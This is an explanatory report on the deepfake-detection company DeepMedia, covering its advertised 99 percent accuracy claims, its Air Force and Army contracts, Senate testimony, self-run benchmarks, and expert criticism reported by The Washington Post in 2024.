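# DeepMedia's accuracy claims for deepfake detection, and the reporting that questioned them

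## What is DeepMedia, and what accuracy did it advertise?

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to pass for real. A deepfake detector is a program that estimates whether a piece of media is a deepfake. DeepMedia, also written Deep Media, is a small company in Oakland, California, that sells such a detector and has advertised accuracy of up to 99.5 percent. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported that experts doubted claims of this kind and the company's expertise. The dispute is about whether anyone outside the company had good reason to believe its numbers. By the time of the report, DeepMedia held research contracts with the US Air Force, and its chief executive had testified before the Senate as an authority on deepfakes.

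### What "99 percent accurate" means

Accuracy is the share of all test items, real and fake, that a detector labels correctly. If a detector is tested on 100 real clips and 100 fake ones, and correctly labels 93 of the real clips and 97 of the fakes, it gets 190 out of 200 right, or 95 percent accuracy. Its false positive rate is 7 percent, because it labeled 7 of the 100 real clips fake, and its false negative rate is 3 percent, because it labeled 3 of the 100 fakes real.

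Another detector could correctly label all 100 real clips, miss 10 of the fakes, and also score 95 percent. A newsroom that wants to avoid calling a real video fake would prefer that detector, but a bank checking phone calls for cloned voices might not. Detectors typically give each clip a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a clip counts as fake. Raising the cut-off reduces the number of real clips labeled fake but lets more fakes through.

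The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on the mix of real and fake clips in the test. If only 100 of 10,000 clips are fake, a program that labels every clip "real" is 99 percent accurate but catches no fakes. A detector that mislabels 1 percent of fake clips and 1 percent of real ones would catch 99 of the fakes but also flag 99 real clips, so half of its alarms would be false. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without both error rates and a description of the test.

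### The company and its two products

Rijul Gupta, a former machine learning engineer, founded DeepMedia with Emma Brown in 2017, according to Tech Brew's August 2022 article *Meet the company working with the Air Force to detect deepfakes*. *Deep Media*, in HigherGov's directory of federal contractors, dates the founding to June 2017 and lists an earlier legal name, Anonymous A.I., Inc. DeepMedia's *Empowering Research with AI-Driven Media Forensics and Detection*, a 2023 slide deck for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, describes Gupta as having a Yale degree in machine learning. It describes Brown, the chief operating officer, as a linguistics expert with Yale degrees in political science and in Russian and Eastern European studies.

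DeepMedia's first product was DubSync, which translates a video, synthesises the speaker's voice in the new language and reanimates the face to match. Gupta and Brown built it because Gupta wanted to talk with his extended family in Hindi. In August 2022 the company had about 20 people, and Gupta expected revenue of $300,000 to $500,000 for the year. The company developed its deepfake detector after DubSync and released a public version, DeepID (earlier DeepIdentify), in August 2023.

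Tech Brew described how the detector worked in 2022. Given a video of President Biden, the software first finds his face, maps points on it, and separates his voice from background noise. Classifiers then label the video and the audio as real or fake. Finally, the software uses convolutional neural networks, a type of model common in image recognition, to try to identify which algorithm produced the fake.

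DeepMedia's main sales argument is that making fakes keeps its detector ahead. Detectors learn from examples, and Gupta thought the public collections were out of date. He said that none of them covered the algorithms behind the March 2022 video in which a fake President Zelensky tells Ukrainian troops to surrender. He added that they had too few Black and Latino faces and too many men, so a detector trained only on them might pass fakes of minorities as authentic. DeepMedia therefore generated its own training data. In Tech Brew's *How this deepfake detection startup is working with the Pentagon*, from August 2023, Gupta called competitors "very reactionary" and said his team followed research on generators closely enough to see where it was going. A month earlier, in Fox Business' *Pentagon turns to AI to help detect deepfakes*, he described a loop in which customers who use the dubbing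 tool supply more real and fake data, the data improve the detector, and "the better our detectors get, the better our generators get as well."

DeepMedia trains its detectors partly on fakes from its own tools. This makes sense, since a detector may well miss a technique it wasn't trained on. But a forger can use another company's generator, or a new one, and skill at catching DeepMedia's own fakes may not carry over. The same weakness affects a demonstration the company gave to win its first Air Force work. According to a 2022 Tech Brew report, the team showed that its own detectors could catch the deepfakes it had generated while other existing tools failed. Training on its own fakes gave DeepMedia a large advantage in that test. The demonstration is decent evidence that the fakes were hard for other detectors to catch, but much weaker evidence that DeepMedia's detector would catch fakes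 made by anyone else.

### The advertised figures up to May 2024

The percentages and the media they covered changed over two years. The last row gives the claim as it appears in *Fooled by AI?* (2024), the news aggregator Best of AI's summary of the Washington Post article.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Accuracy | Media covered | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Gupta | "about 95%" | "most" types of deepfake in synthetic faces, voices and aerial imagery | Tech Brew |
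| July 2023 | Gupta | 99.5% | faces and voices, in audio or video | Fox Business |
| August 2023 | the company | 99% | fake faces and voices | Tech Brew |
| August 2023 | the company | 95% | image manipulation | Tech Brew |
| May 2024 | the aggregator, summarising the Post | 99% | AI-created images, audio and video | Best of AI |

In a profile of the company, the news site Decrypt quoted Brown as claiming "over 95%" accuracy, a figure broad enough to include any of the claims of 99 percent or more.

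The advertised accuracy for faces and voices rose from about 95 percent to 99.5, then fell to 99 a month later, and the November 2023 slides listed overall accuracy of 98 percent for each. On the 200-clip test described above, accuracies of 99.5, 99 and 98 percent would mean one, two and four errors. Differences this small could come from a change of test data or from rounding in an interview, so they don't show that the detector got worse. They suggest that the company had no single settled measurement behind its publicity.

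In 2022, Gupta said that DeepMedia would not release its detectors until they reached 99 percent accuracy, because the worst outcome would be a tool that called real content fake or fake content real. Going from 95 to 99 percent means eliminating four of every five errors. He expected to have a public product by December 2022 or early 2023. DeepID came out in August 2023, and the company claimed 99 percent accuracy for faces and voices, which met Gupta's threshold. The claimed accuracy for image manipulation was lower, at 95 percent, though his promise arguably didn't cover edited images because he had been talking about faces, voices and aerial pictures.

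By May 2024, the summary of the Post's article gave the 99 percent figure for images as well. DeepMedia's detection of fake images may have improved since August 2023. A journalist may also have simplified the claim, or the figure may cover a different category of image, since an image generated entirely by AI is different from an edited photograph.

Gupta did not give the two error rates separately or name the test behind the percentage in any of the interviews. Tech Brew reported in 2022 that DeepMedia used the existing public datasets as benchmarks while training its models, so the 95 percent may have come from those. In that case, it measured performance on fakes that Gupta considered obsolete. If it came from the company's own data instead, DeepMedia chose the fakes used in the test.

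### Government work up to May 2024

The Air Force connection began with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the service's main research organisation. In April 2022, the laboratory announced that it had teamed up with DeepMedia (Leishman, 2022, *Air Force, DeepMedia Collaborating on Deepfake Detection Tech*). Its information directorate in Rome, New York, had come across the company through Tech Connect, a website where firms submit ideas to the Air Force and Space Force. Tech Brew called the arrangement a grant, but AFRL wrote only of "collaborating" in its own account and mentioned neither money nor an accuracy figure.

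DeepMedia then won contracts under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which pays small firms to develop technology for an agency and makes larger awards in Phase II than in Phase I. Defense Daily's *San Francisco-Based Firm Announces DoD SBIR Contracts for Deep Fake Detection* reports that the company announced two Air Force Phase I awards for deepfake detection, together worth $150,000. The announcement was on 28 November, almost certainly in 2022. The Phase II contract followed on 22 May 2023 and was worth $1.25 million, at least two and a half times the revenue that Gupta had forecast for all of 2022.

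The company's release, which ran as AIwire's *DeepMedia Launches $1.25M Deepfake Detection Program with DOD* (2023), describes the purpose in research terms, as investigating whether the technology could "fill capability gaps" in the Air Force. The phrase "highly-accurate" in the release is DeepMedia's own, and the release contains no measurement by the Air Force. The official contract description, which Fox Business quoted, refers to "rapid and accurate deepfake detection to counter Russian and Chinese information warfare", but this describes what DeepMedia was to build, not a test result. In September 2023, Ryan Ofman, then a detection specialist at DeepMedia, described the work as still "ongoing" in *STTR Partnership* (2023), a message to Purdue University researchers proposing a joint bid for a further $75,000 from a sister programme that pairs small firms with research institutions.

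According to Best of AI's summary, The Washington Post counted five military contracts since late 2022, worth nearly $2 million in total. DeepMedia's slides from November 2023 also list five government contracts. The two Phase I awards and the Phase II contract add up to $1.4 million, which leaves a little under $600,000 for the other two. Those two may not be for detection, because Fox Business reported that the Defense Department had also hired DeepMedia to work on a "universal translator" for use among allies. These amounts are consistent with one another, but they all come from the company's announcements and the press, not from the government's award databases, USAspending and SBIR.gov.

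### The $25 million agreement

Decrypt reported a much larger figure, saying that DeepMedia had a $25 million contract. The company's November 2023 slides listed a "$25M CRADA w/ AFRL", meaning a cooperative research and development agreement with the Air Force Research Laboratory.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) lets a federal laboratory work with an outside partner. According to the US Air Force's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* page, the laboratory can commit staff, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, "but not funds", although the partner may provide funds to the laboratory. A CRADA is neither a procurement contract nor a grant, according to the same page. The Department of Energy's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* likewise rules out funds for the non-federal side and excludes procurement contracts.

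So if the slide is right about the type of agreement, the Air Force laboratory did not pay DeepMedia $25 million under it. The sum might be an estimate of what the two sides would contribute in staff time, data and equipment, but the slide has no breakdown.

The contract Decrypt reported and the CRADA are probably the same agreement, though this is an inference. The amounts match, and reporters adding up the company's awards would be unlikely to miss a real $25 million contract, which would be more than twelve times the total the Post found for all five military contracts together. The 2022 collaboration may well have been this CRADA, but AFRL's announcement did not use that term or mention money.

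### The Senate testimony of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Gupta testified on election deepfakes before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta*, he wrote that detection platforms "show great promise for detecting even the highest quality Deepfakes" (Gupta, 2024). He gave no accuracy figure there for his own product or anyone else's.

He did not give a figure aloud either. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), he explains that a detector must catch fakes without calling real things fake, then describes DeepMedia's false positive and false negative rates as "very, very low". Later he spoke of "really high quality accuracy". No senator asked him for a number. Another witness, Zohaib Ahmed of the synthetic voice company Resemble AI, did give a figure of 98 percent for his company's detector.

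Gupta instead showed the senators a few clips, some real and some fake, that his system had labelled correctly, including one he called "the highest quality deepfake made to date". A few clips chosen by the seller can show what a product does, but they cannot establish its error rate. He repeated the argument that making synthetic media helps DeepMedia detect it, saying that the company was "both the cat and the mouse". He also said that he had founded the company in 2017 because he knew deepfakes were coming, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier account that he and Brown started with a dubbing tool and took up detection afterwards.

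Gupta also said that big technology companies were already deploying the software and that DeepMedia worked "very closely" with the 16th Air Force, the intelligence centre NASIC and the US Army. He conceded that detection "by itself is not enough" and had to work alongside watermarks, metadata and other safeguards. After the hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked in writing why watermarks alone would not be enough. The company's reply, in Deep Media's *Questions for the Record* (2024), describes how watermarks, metadata and cryptographic hashes can fail, but does not discuss how often detectors fail.

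## What evidence did DeepMedia give for its figures?

DeepMedia supported its accuracy figures with a demonstration for the Air Force in 2022, a set of slides in November 2023 and, in the summer of 2024, several benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items used to compare detectors. The evidence became more detailed, and by September 2024 the company was publishing separate error rates for its voice detector. But DeepMedia chose the test items every time and, as far as its documents show, did the scoring itself.

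### The 2022 demonstration

The demonstration that won DeepMedia its first Air Force work tested detectors on the company's own fakes, which can distort a comparison. Suppose two companies each make 100 fakes and train a detector on similar ones. Each detector catches 95 of its maker's fakes and 50 of the other company's. A test on only one company's fakes would make that company's detector look almost twice as good as the other, even though the two are equally good. Still, the other tools did miss DeepMedia's fakes, and that may have been a fair reason to fund research.

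Tech Brew's account of the demonstration does not give the number of clips, name the rival tools or mention any real clips. Real clips matter because a program that labels everything fake would also have caught every one of DeepMedia's fakes. An outsider would need the clips and the list of tools to repeat the test.

### The slides of November 2023

DeepMedia's slides for a NIST workshop give much more detail. They list an accuracy figure for each of the nine detectors the company had built, three each for text, voices and faces.

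| Media | Fakes in DeepMedia's collection | Accuracy of the three detectors | "Overall accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 500,000 samples from 5 generators | 88%, 85%, 82% | 85% |
| Voices | over 1 million samples from 10 generators | 97%, 97%, 99% | 98% |
| Faces | 100,000 videos from 15 generators | 94%, 96%, 99% | 98% |

The overall figures for text and voices are the averages of the three detectors' figures, rounded to a whole number. For faces, the average is 96.3 percent, but DeepMedia's overall figure is 98. DeepMedia doesn't explain in the slides how it got 98. It may have combined the three detectors' results, since it describes a "fusion algorithm" that does this, but in its conclusions it mentions only the "potential power" of combining face detectors.

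The source of the test items is a larger problem. Developers normally train a detector on one part of their data and test it on the rest. If a clip ends up in both parts, the detector can score well by memorising it. Even without such overlap, clips from a single collection often share actors, cameras and generators, so a detector can learn the quirks of that collection and then fail on fakes from elsewhere.

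DeepMedia reported face results on four public collections: DFDC, DeeperForensics, CelebDF and FFIW. The first three are also on its list of training sources, and they supply nearly half of the face fakes it itemises (about 31,000 of roughly 63,500). DeepMedia doesn't explain in the text of the slides how it separated training items from test items. Even if it split them properly, as it may well have, good results on those three collections would mostly show that the detector handles more of the same material. FFIW isn't on the itemised training list, so it is the best candidate for a test on unfamiliar material.

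The voice data raise a related doubt. DeepMedia lists about 593,000 fake voice samples, and 500,000 of them came from its own custom generator. The slides don't give the make-up of the voice test, but if it had the same proportions, a detector that caught every one of DeepMedia's own fakes could miss one in eight of the others and still catch 98 percent of all the fakes. Results broken down by generator would show whether the detector did worse on fakes from other sources.

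The slides do have some strengths. DeepMedia tested its voice and face detectors on altered copies of the clips as well as clean ones, and it tested faces at four sizes, from 128 to 1,024 pixels. This is useful because media often lose quality as they circulate online. The company also admitted that detecting AI-written text remained a substantial challenge and that very low resolutions needed more work. An outsider still couldn't have repeated the tests from the slides, because they identify the detectors by in-house names and don't specify the test items.

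### DeepMedia and NIST's scored challenge

NIST hosted the talk but did not test the product. NIST's agenda, *The Third International Workshop on Open Media Forensics Challenge* (2023), lists Gupta as one of several invited keynote speakers, with a 40-minute talk "about Deepmedia" on 15 November.

The workshop accompanied a test called the *Open Media Forensics Challenge*, or OpenMFC, in which teams run their detectors on images or videos whose correct labels NIST withholds. Teams upload their detectors' scores, and NIST evaluates them and posts the results on a public leaderboard. Any organisation in the world can enter for free.

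No team called DeepMedia appears on any of the leaderboards. The company could have entered under another name, but it doesn't report an OpenMFC score in its slides either, so it probably did not take part.

That isn't strong evidence against DeepMedia's figures, because few teams entered. The leaderboard for deepfake videos has three submissions from two teams. The test used only 118 videos, from a 2018 collection, so a high score would have been little evidence that a detector worked on videos from 2023 generators. NIST's rules also forbid participants from using their standing in advertising or claiming that NIST endorses their product, though they may publish their own results.

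Still, the challenge separates making test data from building detectors, while DeepMedia did both. Guan, Ghorbanian and colleagues, the NIST staff who run the challenge, warn in *NIST Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC)* that developers' evaluations of their own systems may not reflect real-world performance. They recommend that the team making the test data work independently of the teams building detectors. Their warning is about the field in general, not about DeepMedia.

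### The image benchmark of August 2024

DeepMedia began releasing benchmarks a few weeks after The Washington Post's article. Its *A New Era in Evaluating Deepfake Detection* (7 June 2024) argued that the industry often tests detectors on fakes a year or two behind the latest generators. This is a good reason for a company that follows generators closely to produce new test material, but a weaker reason for it to test its own detector on that material, since it could give the fakes to an outside tester.

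The image benchmark has 3,000 images, half real and half made by AI. Deep Media classes it as an "in the wild" set, meaning the images came from social media, image boards and other places online. That makes it a better guide to ordinary use than a set of fakes made in-house. It is also large enough that random variation in which images were included would shift an accuracy figure by only about one percentage point. How the company picked the images matters more, because a curator can make a test easy or hard. In its press release of 19 August, Deep Media (2024) calls the images "meticulously curated" but does not explain how it chose them or established which were real.

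The company announced the "highest-ever achieved overall accuracy" on this set without giving a percentage. It did report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. With 1,500 fakes and 1,500 real images, there are 2.25 million possible pairs of a fake and a real image, and a detector with an AUC of 0.96 puts about 90,000 of them in the wrong order.

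AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on where the user sets the cut-off. For the same reason, a customer can't tell from AUC how many errors to expect at a given cut-off. But AUC does set a maximum for accuracy, which here is below 99 percent.

If a detector labels 99 percent of the 3,000 images correctly, it makes 30 errors. Every fake it correctly labels scores above the cut-off and every real image it correctly labels scores below, so all pairs made from those images are in the right order. However the errors are split between real and fake images, at least 2.205 million of the 2.25 million pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is at least 0.98.

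DeepMedia reported an AUC of 0.96, so its detector cannot have reached 99 percent accuracy on this test. The highest accuracy that fits is about 98 percent, and only if the detector's score was far off for every image it misclassified. Accuracy would typically be lower. If the scores of the real images and the fakes form two bell curves of equal width, a common textbook assumption, an AUC of 0.96 goes with about 89 percent accuracy at the best cut-off.

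The AUC of 0.96 that DeepMedia published for its flagship image test is incompatible with the advertised 99 percent on that test. It may still be a good result on hard images, and the company could have reached 99 percent on some other set.

### The voice benchmark of September 2024

The voice results are the best evidence the company offered. On 3 September, DeepMedia (2024) announced a set of more than 200,000 samples from 16 generators and 8,000 speakers. The fakes include output from commercial services such as ElevenLabs and OpenAI and from the open-source programs SoVits and Bark, according to an earlier press release from Deep Media (2024). The company reported 97 percent accuracy, an AUC of 0.98, a false positive rate under 3 percent and a false negative rate of about 3.6 percent.

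A customer can use the two error rates to estimate how the detector would perform on a given mix of real and fake calls. DeepMedia also said that it had not trained the detector on output from 8 of the 16 generators, which addresses the main weakness of the 2022 demonstration. The accuracy is lower than the 99 percent the company had advertised for voices a year earlier, and the error rate is about three times as high. A harder test could explain the drop, and if so, DeepMedia deserves some credit for publishing the less flattering number.

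DeepMedia gave only vague results for the unseen generators. It wrote that accuracy stayed above 95 percent on "most generators", including the unseen ones, but did not name the generators on which accuracy was lower, or say how much lower it was. An average over 200,000 samples can hide a generator whose fakes the detector mostly misses. If each of the 16 generators supplied an equal share of the fakes, the detector could miss half of one generator's fakes and about 0.5 percent of the rest, and still have a false negative rate of 3.6 percent.

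The conditions were also easier than those of a phone call. Deep Media's index lists the voice set under "laboratory" benchmarks. The company generates these benchmarks itself and describes them as "ideal" scenarios where it can more easily control noise and compression. Deep Media's *Unveiling The World’s Largest Public Benchmark for High-Fidelity GenAI Voice Detection* (2024) calls the set "In-The-Wild" in its abstract, but the index is probably right, since it lists a separate in-the-wild voice set as "coming soon".

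### Two smaller tests

Deep Media's *Staying Ahead of AI* (2024), dated 20 August, reported 97.18 percent accuracy on images from Grok2, a then-new system that used the FLUX image generator. Its index puts the test set at about 250 images, all AI-made. The percentage would fit 241 correct answers out of 248. Because the set had no real images, the result cannot include a false positive rate, and a program that labels everything fake would have scored 100 percent. The test was a quick check that the detector could handle a new generator, and the detector seems to have passed.

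DeepMedia gave a much fuller breakdown for a different task, identifying which generator made an image. For *Generator Attribution in GenAI Images* (2024), the company tested a model on 8,000 images, 2,000 each from DALL-E, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. Overall accuracy was 90.54 percent. The model correctly identified 95 percent of the Midjourney images but only 84 percent of the Firefly images, and it misattributed 167 Stable Diffusion images to Firefly. A similar table for the voice results would have made them easier to judge. The test did not measure whether the model could tell real photographs from fakes, because the set contained no photographs. The company listed that task as a "crucial area for ongoing research", along with tests on images designed to fool the model.

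### Could outsiders repeat the 2024 tests?

DeepMedia called its benchmarks public, but researchers had to fill in a form and wait for approval, and the company reserved the right to withdraw access to the audio set. Some control is reasonable for a large library of cloned voices, but it also meant that DeepMedia decided who could check its work.

An approved researcher could run any detector on the data, but repeating DeepMedia's own result would also require DeepMedia's detector, in the version and at the cut-off used for the original test. A successful repeat would confirm only that DeepMedia had calculated its result correctly. Testing whether the detector works on other people's fakes would require fakes from outside the dataset.

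### What the named partners did

DeepMedia's press release describes the image set as the result of "collaborative efforts" with Purdue University, the University at Buffalo and SRI International, a research institute in California. Although all three are respected in the field, the company did not claim that they had checked the results or say what each had contributed. DeepMedia's *Unveiling The World's Largest Public Benchmark for High-Fidelity GenAI Image Detection* (2024) shows the partners only as a row of logos.

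The clearest evidence concerning Purdue is the message Ofman sent in September 2023 to propose a joint funding bid. Ofman offered the Purdue team DeepMedia's datasets and said the company was "more than willing" to share its trained detectors. If Purdue accepted, its researchers would have been well placed to test the detectors, but the message contains no test result.

The evidence of a link with Buffalo is even weaker. Siwei Lyu, who directs the university's media forensics laboratory, gave a keynote at the NIST workshop the day before Gupta did. Speaking at the same workshop is not evidence of a joint project, let alone an evaluation.

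DeepMedia was a little more specific about SRI. It credited the institute's expertise with helping to make the voice set comprehensive and with "the continued refinement of our detection algorithms". If that is accurate, SRI helped to improve the product and so was not an independent examiner of it. In Deep Media's *Protecting Democracy* (2024), Gupta also mentioned the company's "involvement with the DARPA AI Force", probably an open challenge on detecting AI-made images run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Gupta gave no score from the challenge, though one would have been much stronger evidence than a logo.

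### What these error rates mean when fakes are rare

Even if DeepMedia's figures are exactly right, their practical meaning depends on how common fakes are. In its 2023 slides, the company promised to process "millions of videos per day". Suppose a platform checks a million videos and one in a thousand is fake, giving 1,000 fakes and 999,000 real videos. The proportion is only an illustration, as is the use of the voice detector's error rates for video.

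| Fakes among a million videos | Real videos wrongly flagged | Fakes missed | Fakes caught | Real videos flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 3.6% | 964 | 29,970 | 3% |
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 1% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 3% | 3.6% | 482,000 | 15,000 | 97% |

If both error rates are 1 percent, as "99 percent accurate" suggests, about 10 of every 11 flagged videos are real. At the error rates from the voice benchmark, about 31 of every 32 are real. But if half the videos were fake, 97 to 99 percent of those flagged would be fake.

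Such a detector can still be useful. It cuts a million videos to about 31,000 and keeps 96 percent of the fakes, so fakes are some 30 times more common among the flagged videos than in the original million. But if a person spends two minutes on each flagged video, checking them all takes about 1,000 hours. A platform that deleted flagged videos automatically would remove almost 30,000 real ones. A newsroom that submits only clips it already suspects is closer to the even mix, so the benchmark figures are a much better guide to the results it would get.

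A platform could reduce the false alarms by raising the cut-off. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector would flag only 999 of the real videos, and about half of its flags could be right. The buyer would then need to know how many fakes the detector still catches at that setting. DeepMedia did not include that number in its announcement of either the image or the voice results.

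## What did the press report, and what followed?

The Washington Post published *Fooled by AI? These firms sell deepfake detection that's 'REAL 100%'* on 12 May 2024, less than a month after Gupta's Senate testimony. DeepMedia had not yet released any of its benchmarks, so the public evidence for its figures was the Air Force demonstration and the NIST slides. DeepMedia's known claims never went above 99.5 percent, so the "100%" in the headline probably refers to another firm or to the label a detector puts on a clip.

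This report relies on two second-hand accounts of the article. Best of AI's summary covers only the 99 percent claim, the military contracts and the Senate appearance. The details about DeepMedia's staff and the experts' criticisms come from a longer rewrite on another news site, which paraphrases nearly all of them. The total value of the company's five military contracts is nearly $2 million in the summary and over $2 million in the rewrite. The difference is small, but the rewrite is clearly not a perfect guide to the original.

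Neither account mentions the reporters testing the detector, finding a clip it got wrong, or having a measurement that contradicted the 99 percent figure. Going by these accounts, the article gave reasons to doubt the figure but did not show it was false.

### What the LinkedIn profiles can show

The reporters looked up DeepMedia's employees on LinkedIn. They found one machine learning engineer, who had finished an undergraduate degree in astrophysics two years earlier. They found no apparent PhDs, AI specialists or forensic scientists. Experts took this as a sign that the company was disconnected from a fast-moving research community.

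LinkedIn profiles are weak evidence about any one person, because people write their own and some let them go out of date. A search of employees would also miss outside advisers. Job titles are a poor guide too. Gupta had been a machine learning engineer before founding the company, so "no AI specialists" can only be true of the rest of the staff. The podcast Software Engineering Daily (2024) introduced Ofman on 28 May as a lead engineer, which the reporters may not have counted as an AI job. The astrophysics degree doesn't rule out AI expertise, since astrophysicists spend much of their time on statistics and on finding faint signals in noisy images.

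The profiles are better evidence about the company as a whole. DeepMedia was probably short of specialists, because if a firm of about 20 people had employed several forensic researchers, at least one would probably have listed the degree.

A buyer can't tell from a shortage of researchers how often the detector is wrong. Having professors on the team doesn't guarantee a good detector, and a small team can get good results by adapting published models. Ofman described something close to this on the podcast, saying the company was "constantly testing all of the newest state-of-the-art detectors" to find ones that were good at different techniques. This might also explain how a company with one machine learning engineer could report results for nine detectors. But DeepMedia's sales argument was that its people followed research on generators closely enough to see where it was going, and a shortage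 of researchers is a reason to doubt that.

The podcast also gives a little direct evidence of Ofman's technical knowledge, and it is mixed. He correctly named generative adversarial networks (in which a generator and a detector train against each other), diffusion models and transformers as technologies behind modern deepfakes. But he said that self-attention, the central mechanism of transformers, means that models "can auto-correct themselves". Self-attention lets a model weigh each part of its input against the other parts, and doesn't correct errors. He also said that generators are trained by reinforcement learning, but then described a model guessing whether labelled examples were real or fake and being told the answer, which is how developers ordinarily train a detector. He was simplifying out loud, so it would be unfair to conclude much from this.

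### "Trust me" and self-grading

Wael Abd-Almageed, a Clemson University professor who specialises in deepfakes, objected to the lack of outside proof. The rewrite paraphrases him as saying that Gupta's "trust me" does not work in science, though the phrase is probably Abd-Almageed's description of the company's attitude, not something Gupta said.

This criticism holds even if the 99 percent figure was right. By May 2024 DeepMedia had published percentages, but it had not released its test items or named an outside examiner. A company whose detector was 80 percent accurate could have published the same figures. DeepMedia had a legitimate reason to keep the detector closed, because forgers with unlimited access could adjust a fake until it passed. But it could have let a trusted tester use the detector in private.

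Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized the industry as a whole. He had spoken that month with four developers who claimed almost flawless detection. He said start-ups could raise their numbers by testing themselves leniently, because developers often train a model on one collection of deepfakes and then test it on fakes of the same kind. It is unclear whether DeepMedia was one of the four. His description fits the evidence DeepMedia had published by then, since three of the four public collections behind its face results were also on its list of training sources.

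Farid also pointed out that misleading media may not contain the patterns a detector has learned. A new generator can leave different traces, and a genuine photograph with a false caption has no AI traces. He therefore wanted detection to combine computer programming with forensics, physics and open-source intelligence (investigation using publicly available material). His firm, Get Real Labs, uses machine learning but also checks shadows, geometry, compression settings and reverse image search results.

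These checks can work on a fake from an unfamiliar generator. In a sunlit photograph, lines drawn from points on objects through the matching points on their shadows should all meet at one point, and an image generator can easily get this wrong. A reverse image search may find an older copy of a photograph, with its true date and place.

Get Real Labs competes with DeepMedia, so Farid stood to gain from doubts about firms that relied on machine learning alone. He was also cautious about his own product, saying the science was not yet good enough to give clients a "final answer", though his firm might eventually get there. In an interview with Entrepreneur, he admitted he had been "a little nervous" about whether the firm could build something that worked. DeepMedia's own slides show the overlap between training and test collections, so the main criticism does not depend on his word.

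### Did DeepMedia reply?

Neither account of the article includes a reply from DeepMedia, though the accounts may have left one out. The company doesn't seem to have responded publicly afterwards. Its press page has no entries between 17 April and 4 June 2024, so it lists neither the article nor a response. It does list a Washington Post Live event from 21 March, but few companies would include critical coverage on a page meant for publicity.

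On the podcast, which came out 16 days after the article, Ofman said that there was "no silver bullet detector" and that DeepMedia therefore combined several. The interview shouldn't count as a reply to the article, though parts of it sound like one, because he may have recorded it before the article appeared.

Ofman's description of DeepMedia's software still bears on Farid's criticism. He said the software splits a video into frames, cuts out the faces and isolates the audio. The company then uses detectors with different strengths, such as one that is good at faces and another at telling foreground from background.

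Combining detectors helps when one catches what another misses, but it involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed fakes. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag 2 percent of real clips, and their mistakes are unrelated. A system that raises an alarm when either detector flags a clip will wrongly flag almost 4 percent of real clips. A system that requires both detectors to flag a clip will wrongly flag only 0.04 percent, but it will miss every fake that only one of them can spot. There are cleverer ways to weigh the scores, but none can catch a fake whose traces all the detectors fail to recognise, which was Farid's worry.

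Wider training data could reduce that problem. Ofman said the company used open datasets, films, audiobooks and recordings of people it had paid. It also rebalanced the data by race, age and gender, which should make the detector fairer to the people it examines but won't necessarily help it recognise new generators.

DeepMedia's closest thing to a reply was a series of benchmarks, which it began announcing on 7 June, less than four weeks after the article. They partly met Abd-Almageed's demand for proof, and the September voice test partly addressed Farid's point about familiar fakes by including unseen generators. DeepMedia said it made the benchmarks because the industry's tests were out of date. The timing suggests a response to the article, but the company may well have started before May, since assembling thousands of images and over 200,000 voice samples takes time.

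### From 99 percent to "more than 95%"

In October 2024, Gupta gave a lower accuracy figure in an article for the website of Carahsoft, a company that resells technology to government agencies. He wrote that detection technology "will never be 100% accurate", but that DeepMedia regularly achieved "more than 95% accuracy" in identifying AI-generated images, audio and video (reported in Edwards, 2024).

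The October claim of "more than 95%" isn't clearly a retreat from the 99 percent claim, although it allows for up to five times as many errors. "More than 95%" includes 99 percent, and the company had used the lower figure before, including for image manipulation in August 2023, as Tech Brew reported. The October claim also covers three kinds of media, so the figure has to be low enough to hold for the kind the detector judges least accurately. The word "regularly" suggests a level the detector usually reaches, whereas 99 percent may have been its best result.

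The admission that detection is imperfect also predated the article. Gupta had told senators in April that detection was not enough by itself.

Even 95 percent may be too high for images, given the AUC DeepMedia had reported on its main image benchmark two months earlier. But Gupta did not name a test in the passage Edwards quoted, so he may have been referring to easier images.

He also described a fairly modest role for the product, calling its accuracy "a force multiplier for analysts". An analyst can weigh the detector's score against other evidence before acting, so its mistakes do less harm.

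By September 2025 DeepMedia was advertising a "high-accuracy" platform on its "about" page, *We are Innovation Leaders*, without giving a percentage. It also described itself there as "rapidly becoming the gold standard" in its market. But the company doesn't seem to have publicly withdrawn the 99 percent claim.

### Government work after the article

DeepMedia stayed in public view and kept seeking government customers. Its press page has entries from June 2024 for a United Nations summit in Geneva, where the company appeared alongside Adobe and Microsoft, and for a story in which Gupta, as a "synthetic media expert", compared Scarlett Johansson's voice with one of OpenAI's. GovEvents' *Benchmarking the Battle Against Deepfakes* (2024) advertised a free online talk by Gupta for federal, state and local agencies on 24 September. A "Deep Media Government Team" at Carahsoft organised the talk,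 and its topics included the importance of standardised benchmarks. GovEvents' *Unmasking Digital Deception* advertised another of Gupta's talks for agencies, with a live demonstration for investigators.

DeepMedia won its largest known contract eight months after the Post's article. On 10 January 2025, the US Army awarded it $1,499,979 under Phase II of the SBIR programme, according to HigherGov's *W5170125C0059* (2025). The Army reserved the competition for small businesses and received five bids. The fixed-price contract was due to run for 18 months, until 10 July 2026. By April 2025 the Army had committed the full amount.

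So the article did not stop DeepMedia from getting military work. The award is weaker evidence of whether the Army believed the accuracy figures. The official description of the work is just "Phase II award", and the Defense Department had also hired the company to work on translation, so the award may not be for detection. The Army's evaluators may not have known about the article, or they may have read it and decided that a research contract was worth the risk.

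An agency can buy a product that a firm developed under Phase II through a Phase III contract, using money from outside the SBIR programme. A Phase III contract for DeepMedia's detector would be much better evidence that a government user had tried it and wanted to keep it, but no such contract has come to light.

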